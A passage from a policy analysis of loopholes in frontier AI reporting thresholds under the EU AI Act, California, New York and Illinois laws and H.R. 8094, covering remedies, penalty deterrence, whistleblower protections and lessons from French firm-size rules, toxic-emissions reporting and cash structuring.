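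The U.S. House of Representatives bill, H.R. 8094, has a much wider gap because it exempts any "fully open-source model", whatever its compute or abilities, and doesn't define the term. Congress could adopt the EU's conditions for the exemption and end it above a set amount of compute. That would affect companies such as DeepSeek, but they already publish most of the figures they would have to report. Neither change would help a regulator much once the weights are public, because the developer can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

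New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI. A company could sponsor a large training run at a university and later sell the model. The legislature could prevent this by ending the exemption once anyone uses the model commercially, which would not affect purely academic projects.

### Dividing users and revenue

H.R. 8094 would cover a company whose model has more than 10 million monthly users in total, including people who use it through other companies' products. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the threshold by offering one model in five apps with 3 million users each. But if each app had its own fine-tuned version and each version counted as a separate model, none would reach 10 million. The FTC could close this gap by adding up the users of all versions from one pre-training run.

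Developers would then need user figures from the businesses that build apps on their models. Someone who used two of the apps would be counted twice unless the companies compared their customer lists. A rough estimate would be better, because comparing lists would sacrifice too much privacy for the added accuracy. Users of downloaded models are even harder to count, because people can copy a model from one another without the developer knowing.

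The state laws make it difficult to hide revenue in a subsidiary. California and New York combine the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. Both states, along with Illinois, define an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. The $500 million revenue threshold matters most in Illinois, where developers that exceed it face an annual audit, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains.

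The definition doesn't cover a partner that has no control over the developer. Suppose a developer earns $300 million in licence fees from a cloud company that makes $2 billion by selling access to the model. If the cloud company owns only a quarter of the developer and has no other control over it, the developer may stay below the threshold. Lawmakers could count an exclusive distributor's sales of the model as the developer's revenue. The distributor would then have to share its sales figures, but most such contracts probably require that already.

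New York's disclosure statement could help regulators find out who controls a developer. According to the New York State Senate text, a private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. But only developers above the revenue threshold have to file, so regulators won't get statements from the companies whose status is in doubt.

### Withholding a model from one jurisdiction

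A company can lawfully avoid a country's rules by not selling there. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer isn't the provider of a model if it has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, that company becomes the provider. The law still covers the model, but the new provider may know very little about how the developer trained it. The AI Office could accept an incomplete file only if the new provider showed that it had asked the developer for the missing figures.

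Withholding a model is less useful against the American state laws. New York's applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. California's has no explicit territorial limit, though the state's courts generally presume that its laws don't apply elsewhere, according to Cooley. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. A laboratory in San Francisco that blocked Californian customers would probably still be subject to California's law because it trains its models there.

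No state can do much about a model that a company develops and sells entirely elsewhere. Governments could share the filings they receive with each other, but developers would reasonably worry about who else might read them. If a jurisdiction imposes heavy duties on developers, its residents may also lose access to some models.

### Rules that cover several gaps

Lawmakers could keep closing these gaps one at a time, but developers can change their methods faster than legislatures can amend laws. The table gives a rough judgement of how much five general remedies would help, assuming developers report truthfully.

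| Route | Pooling affiliates and model lineages | Naming parent models | Registration from 10^24 FLOP | Designation of a model | Anti-avoidance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Splitting training between companies | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated modification | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Rarely |
| Internal use | No | No | Yes | Partly | Rarely |
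| More computation per answer | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Several models in one product | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Rarely |
| Dividing users or revenue | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Withholding from a jurisdiction | No | No | No | No | No |

#### A lower threshold for registration

A low registration threshold is the cheapest of these remedies. Renting enough H100s for 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million, and a company that can afford this can afford to file a one-page notice with the model's name, parents and planned compute. The distilled model in the earlier example, with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, would appear on the register alongside its parent. Some developers would stay just below 10^24 FLOP, but they would have to give up far more capability than if they stayed below a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26.

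A regulator would also have more forms to read. Crowell & Moring cite a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and there would be many more above 10^24. Most forms would need no action, but the AI Office would have to identify the few that did.

#### Powers to designate a model

The EU's power to designate individual models covers the widest range of gaps. The 10^25 FLOP threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. Legally, any general-purpose model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models poses systemic risk, even if it took far less compute to train. But until the Commission adopts further measures, only the compute threshold and large modifications of a systemic-risk model trigger the duty to notify. A provider could therefore have an unusually capable model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP that legally poses systemic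 risk, without having to report it.

If the Commission designates a model on the criteria in Annex XIII, the duties begin when it informs the provider. But if it designates a model because the provider failed to give a required notice, the duties apply from when the model met the condition. A developer that stays just below the compute threshold may therefore gain some time, even if the Commission eventually designates its model.

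Designation makes the law less predictable for honest developers, who can't be sure in advance whether it applies to them. Under Article 52(5) of the AI Act, a provider designated on the Annex XIII criteria can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal. It would help developers more if the Commission published the test scores likely to lead to designation, so that they could plan for it.

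American regulators have less power. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions. New York's new AI office, in the Department of Financial Services, can write rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". It could probably require frontier developers to name parent models or report their compute. But the act applies only to frontier models, so the office probably couldn't impose these requirements on a model below 10^26 operations.

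H.R. 8094 would let the FTC change the bill's thresholds for users, downloads and compute by regulation. The bill would also cover a company whose model performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk, or could easily be modified to do so. Companies might disagree about what that means, so the FTC would have to give a company at least 14 days' notice that it was covered before taking enforcement action. A company unsure whether it was covered would have some reason to wait for that notice before reporting.

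#### A general anti-avoidance rule

Tax authorities have long dealt with companies that follow the letter of the law and defeat its purpose. Since 2019, EU countries have had to let them ignore a corporate arrangement if one of its main purposes is a tax advantage that defeats the aim of the law, and it lacks valid commercial reasons. New York's "acting in concert" wording does a little of the same work for AI. A broader rule could read:

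*If a developer arranges the training, ownership or release of models mainly to stay below a threshold, and the arrangement has no substantial technical or commercial purpose, the regulator may treat the models, companies or users involved as one.*

A rule against arrangements made to avoid reporting would cover two subsidiaries that each train half a model, or a company that creates five nearly identical versions to split its users among them. It wouldn't cover most distillation, which companies do because small models are cheaper to run, or internal use for safety testing. Lawmakers who object to those practices need specific rules against them.

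An anti-avoidance rule also depends on evidence of purpose. An email proposing to split a run to stay under 10^26 would be strong evidence, but a careful company wouldn't write one, so the regulator would usually have to compare the arrangement with what a company would do if the threshold didn't exist. For example, it could ask why two subsidiaries used the same code, data and engineers.

A vague rule could discourage honest developers from training efficiently, since a model that finishes just below the threshold, at 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, might look suspicious. To reduce this risk, the regulator could give binding answers in advance to developers who describe their plans, as many tax authorities do. If a developer fully disclosed an arrangement that was then judged to break the rule, it would have to file the missing reports but would not be fined.

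## Penalties, whistleblowers and lessons from other self-reporting rules

Better definitions do nothing to stop a developer from reporting a false figure. If G is what the developer gains from a false report, p is the chance that the regulator detects it, and F is the penalty, the false report pays when

G > p × F

If a developer would gain $2 million by filing a false report and the regulator detects one false report in ten, the penalty has to exceed $20 million to deter it. This calculation leaves out honesty and reputation, and a company might well lose more from the scandal than from the fine. But it can be used to judge whether a law's penalty would deter false reporting by itself.

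### What a false report would cost

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could save $20 million in testing, legal work and delay by reporting a model as below the threshold. California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, or about 53 minutes of that developer's revenue. Even if the state were certain to detect the false report, the developer would be $19 million better off after paying the maximum penalty for one violation.

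In the EU, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. For this developer, 3% is $300 million, so the false report would pay only if the chance of detection were below 6.7%. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, including those with no sales yet.

Actual fines may be much lower. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel the fine. If the developer expected a $60 million fine, the chance of detection would have to be at least 33% to deter it.

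New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*. A developer that hid a model could break several duties at once, but the state laws don't specify how to count violations. If a court counted ten, the maximum penalty would be $10 million in California. In New York and Illinois, it would be $28 million if nine of the ten counted as later violations, and a 71% chance of detection would then be enough to deter the developer.

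Lawmakers in California and New York considered larger penalties. An earlier version of SB 53 capped them at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Cooley reports that New York's original act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A percentage of revenue would work better than any of these fixed amounts, because it grows with the company.

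In all three states, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue has to publish a transparency report, but these penalties don't apply if it fails to do so.

The EU's much larger fines deter only if the AI Office can find false reports and is willing to act on them. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) reported in July that the office had 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Politics may also affect the size of a fine. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened a response. A developer might reasonably expect the Commission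 to hesitate to impose the maximum fine.

### False, late and missing reports

The state laws do least about false figures. California's SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. It doesn't cover a false parameter count or compute total unless the figure makes one of those statements misleading. The New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) uses the same wording, and Illinois appears to follow the same pattern. California and New York exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

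A developer that understates its compute may still break the law by failing to publish a report. The good-faith exception doesn't cover missing documents, although an honest mistake should lead to a smaller penalty.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False parameter count or compute total | Not directly | Not directly | Apparently not directly | Yes |
| Late report | Incident reports after 15 days | Incident reports after 72 hours | Incident reports after 72 hours | Late notices and answers to the Commission |
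| Missing report | Yes | Yes | Yes, and a missing audit | Yes |

The EU can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This includes reporting a false parameter count, but not making a careful estimate that turns out to be wrong.

In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In all three states, the maximum penalty for a late incident report is the same however long the delay. A developer that has already missed the deadline therefore has little financial reason to hurry, except that a court may treat a long delay as more serious.

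New York and Illinois take a more sensible approach to their disclosure statements, which identify a developer and its owners. A developer that fails to file one, or to correct false information in it, can owe $1,000 a day, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets out for New York. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in enough to cover a year of these fines in about 19 minutes, but a daily fine still gives it a reason to correct an error today instead of next month. Both states let the responsible agency decide what else the statement must contain. An agency could arguably add training compute, and the daily fine would then apply to a false compute figure.

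### Why insiders matter

Outside estimates would usually miss a report that gave half a model's true size, but many of the developer's own engineers would know the right number. If n employees know that a report is false, and each independently has a chance q of telling the regulator, the chance that at least one does is

p = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person who knows about a false report has a 1% chance of disclosing it, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 18% with 20 people and 87% with 200. These figures are only illustrative, because real decisions aren't independent and fear of dismissal can silence a whole team. Still, a parameter count is probably harder to falsify than a compute total, because many engineers need the count for their work, while only a few people add up compute from several clusters.

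SB 53's own whistleblower protections are poorly suited to exposing false compute reports. In AGORA's copy of the law, a "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training jobs or an accountant who pays the cloud bills could probably expose a false compute total, but neither is likely to qualify. They would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. The legislature also removed contractors from the bill's protections, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature.

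Covered employees have fairly strong rights. They can report a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must share these reports with their officers and directors every quarter, but an officer accused in a report doesn't receive that report. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the company's action, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

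SB 53's protections bind only frontier developers, so they may not cover an employee who wrongly suspects that a model has secretly crossed the threshold. If the employee reports a total above 10^26 operations and the true figure is 9 × 10^25, the employer may not be a frontier developer, and the employee would again depend on general whistleblower law. The legislature could fix this by protecting anyone who reasonably believes that their employer has crossed the threshold.

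New York's amendment removed the act's whistleblower section, as Cooley notes. Illinois has protections similar to California's and also amended its general Whistleblower Act to cover good-faith reports of violations, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Wilson Sonsini points out that California lets covered employees sue over retaliation, while Illinois's AI act rules out private lawsuits. The amended Whistleblower Act may still let Illinois employees sue.

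The EU's channel is open to more people. Anyone professionally connected to a provider of a general-purpose model can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* to send the AI Office a report and supporting documents, anonymously and in any EU language. A secure inbox lets the office ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. Whistleblowers should receive feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has protected them against retaliation for reports about the AI Act.

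That protection may not help an engineer in San Francisco, whose employer is subject to Californian employment law. Anonymity would be the engineer's main defence, but a weak one if only five people knew the figure. Companies that build on a model can complain to the European Commission through a separate channel, but they have to identify themselves and seldom know a closed model's size.

None of these laws provides rewards for whistleblowers. The US securities regulator offers them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases above $1 million. A 30% share of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $300,000, which may not be enough to persuade a well-paid researcher to risk their career. Even 1% of the EU's maximum in the example would be $3 million. A large reward could also attract weak or malicious claims, so it would make sense to pay only after the regulator confirms the report.

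### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labour rules begin when a firm has 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and a profit-sharing plan for staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax data covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and focused on about 200,000 manufacturers. It found a spike in the number of firms with 49 employees and a sharp drop at 50. About 12% of firms stayed at exactly 49 for two years running, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52.

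The number of firms normally falls smoothly as firm size increases. Garicano and colleagues used the departure from that pattern to estimate that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour and caused a loss of 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

Many French firms that declared 49 employees had more, according to *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022). The tax data, which contain the headcount that each employer declares, show a spike at 49. The spike disappeared when Askenazy and colleagues recalculated headcount from payroll records using the same definition. They therefore attribute it to under-reporting rather than to firms staying small to avoid a threshold.

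Under-reporting was closely tied to the threshold. The share of firms that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% when true size reached 50. Firms with 50 employees became more likely to leave out one employee, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on. Innocent errors would not produce this pattern. The share of firms that had a works council, or had at least tried to elect one, jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount passed 49. It barely changed when the true headcount, counted in full-time jobs, passed 49.

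The two groups don't fully agree about the payroll data. Garicano and colleagues also saw a break at 50 there, though a fainter one, and their cost estimate depends more on a shortage of larger firms than on the spike. Askenazy and colleagues are more convincing about the spike because they matched the definitions and found the staircase. They also did not find that firms which understated their size grew more slowly afterwards.

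An employer that declared the wrong headcount on its tax return risked almost nothing, but it could owe a fine for each wrong or missing line in its payroll declarations. AI regulators should similarly look for figures that would be costly for a developer to falsify, such as those on cloud invoices.

A regulator can't look for a spike in AI models just below a reporting threshold, as economists did with French firms near 50 employees. With about 30 models above 10^26 operations, three or four just below that line could easily be chance. Compute also often jumps severalfold from one model to the next, while firms usually hire a few people at a time. But a regulator could audit all 30 models, which would be impossible with so many French firms.

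France has since tried to make its threshold less abrupt. Under a 2019 law, some duties begin only after a firm has been above the threshold for five years in a row, so firms need not worry about crossing it during a brief busy period. A five-year delay would be useless for AI, because if efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls almost 8,000-fold in that time.

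### Factories' reports of toxic emissions

American factories report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, and the agency publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory. The agency also runs air monitors, so researchers could compare the reports with measurements. Factories reported large falls in their emissions, but concentrations at the monitors did not always fall by a similar amount.

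The researchers also examined the first digits of the reported numbers. In many collections of figures that range widely in size, a number begins with the digit d with probability

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of numbers start with 1 and less than 5% start with 9. Numbers that people invent or guess tend not to fit this pattern. The first digits of the monitors' readings showed a similar decline, but those of the factories' figures for lead and nitric acid did not. In a later test, the inventory as a whole did fit Benford's law, so the problem may be limited to certain chemicals.

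An odd pattern of digits doesn't prove dishonesty. An evaluation published by NACWA, an association of American water agencies, found that factories had misread the rules on acids in wastewater and reported nitric acid used to neutralise other waste as a release, when they should have reported zero. Data from the inventory led a ProPublica reporter to what looked like a scandal over cancer-causing air in Portland, but the reporter then discovered that it wasn't true. Errors can also make a company look worse than it is, so a regulator that treats every wrong figure as a lie will punish some honest companies.

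Reporting did become more accurate in one case, after a 2001 rule lowered the amount of lead that triggers a report to 100 pounds a year. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014) used digit tests and found that the accuracy of factories' figures improved significantly. The paper's subtitle calls the result a puzzle, and it isn't obvious why a lower threshold should have this effect. Factories may have had less to gain from adjusting their figures once almost all of them had to report anyway. If so, the result would support a low registration threshold for AI.

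Digit tests would be nearly useless for AI because there would be too few reports. Out of 30 compute totals, about nine should begin with 1, but anything from four to 14 would be unremarkable. Comparing reports with independent measurements is more promising, but compute can't be monitored from outside the way air pollution can, so the comparison would have to rely on chip and billing records. Trends would also be harder to interpret. An 80% fall in a factory's reported emissions is suspicious if its equipment hasn't changed, but an AI developer could honestly report that the compute it needs for the same capability fell by 80% within a year.

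### Splitting cash deposits

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. A customer who splits a larger sum into smaller deposits to avoid the report commits a crime called structuring, even if the money was obtained legally. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to the statute's text on govinfo. It rises to ten years if the customer is also breaking another law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (2024).

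In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned the structuring conviction of Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler who had paid a casino debt with cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. The court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within months. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*, prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant acted to avoid the report.

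An AI law could borrow that test of purpose, which would fit well with a general anti-avoidance rule. It could also have the cloud provider file the report, as the bank does, since a provider has less reason than its customer to hide a large training run.

The criminal penalty for structuring is harder to transfer to AI reporting. Anyone can count $10,000 in cash, but two competent engineers may disagree by 30% about a model's compute. People seldom have a good reason to make five deposits of $9,000 in a week, whereas developers train models in stages and at several sites for ordinary technical reasons. Unusual patterns also stand out to banks because they see millions of transactions, and no regulator will have that many training runs to compare. The severity of the sentences isn't evidence that they work, because measuring how much structuring they prevent would require knowing how much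 goes undetected.

### What reduces false reporting

The evidence is strongest for independent measurement. Askenazy and colleagues recommend that the French authorities routinely use payroll records to enforce the law. For AI, the closest equivalent would be to routinely check every developer's report against cloud providers' chip-hour records.

Graduated duties reduce the gain from a false report. In the earlier example, the developer saved $20 million by staying below one threshold, and the EU needed a 6.7% chance of detection to deter it. If four thresholds each added duties worth $5 million, a developer just above one of them would gain only $5 million by reporting a figure below it, and a 1.7% chance of detection would deter it. To avoid all four, it would have to tell a much bigger lie, which is easier to detect.

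The French data support the first half of this argument, because false reports rose exactly where the duties began, but they don't show that graduated duties would have prevented those reports. Graduated duties also can't make up for very small fines, since a saving of $5 million is five times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

Liability for named officers has the least evidence behind it. An April 2024 version of the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a yearly certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury. SB 53 has no similar requirement. Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the audit report, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but that makes the auditor answerable for the audit and doesn't make an executive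 answerable for the reported figures.

The case for officer liability is still persuasive. An executive can't treat a perjury charge as a business expense, the way a company can treat a $1 million fine. An executive who has to sign will probably ask the engineers how they arrived at the number, which could catch honest mistakes too. The certificate should cover the method, the list of clusters and the error range, because nobody can swear to the exact compute of a large training run. If it required an exact figure, careful executives would refuse to sign, and the job might go to someone who asked fewer questions.
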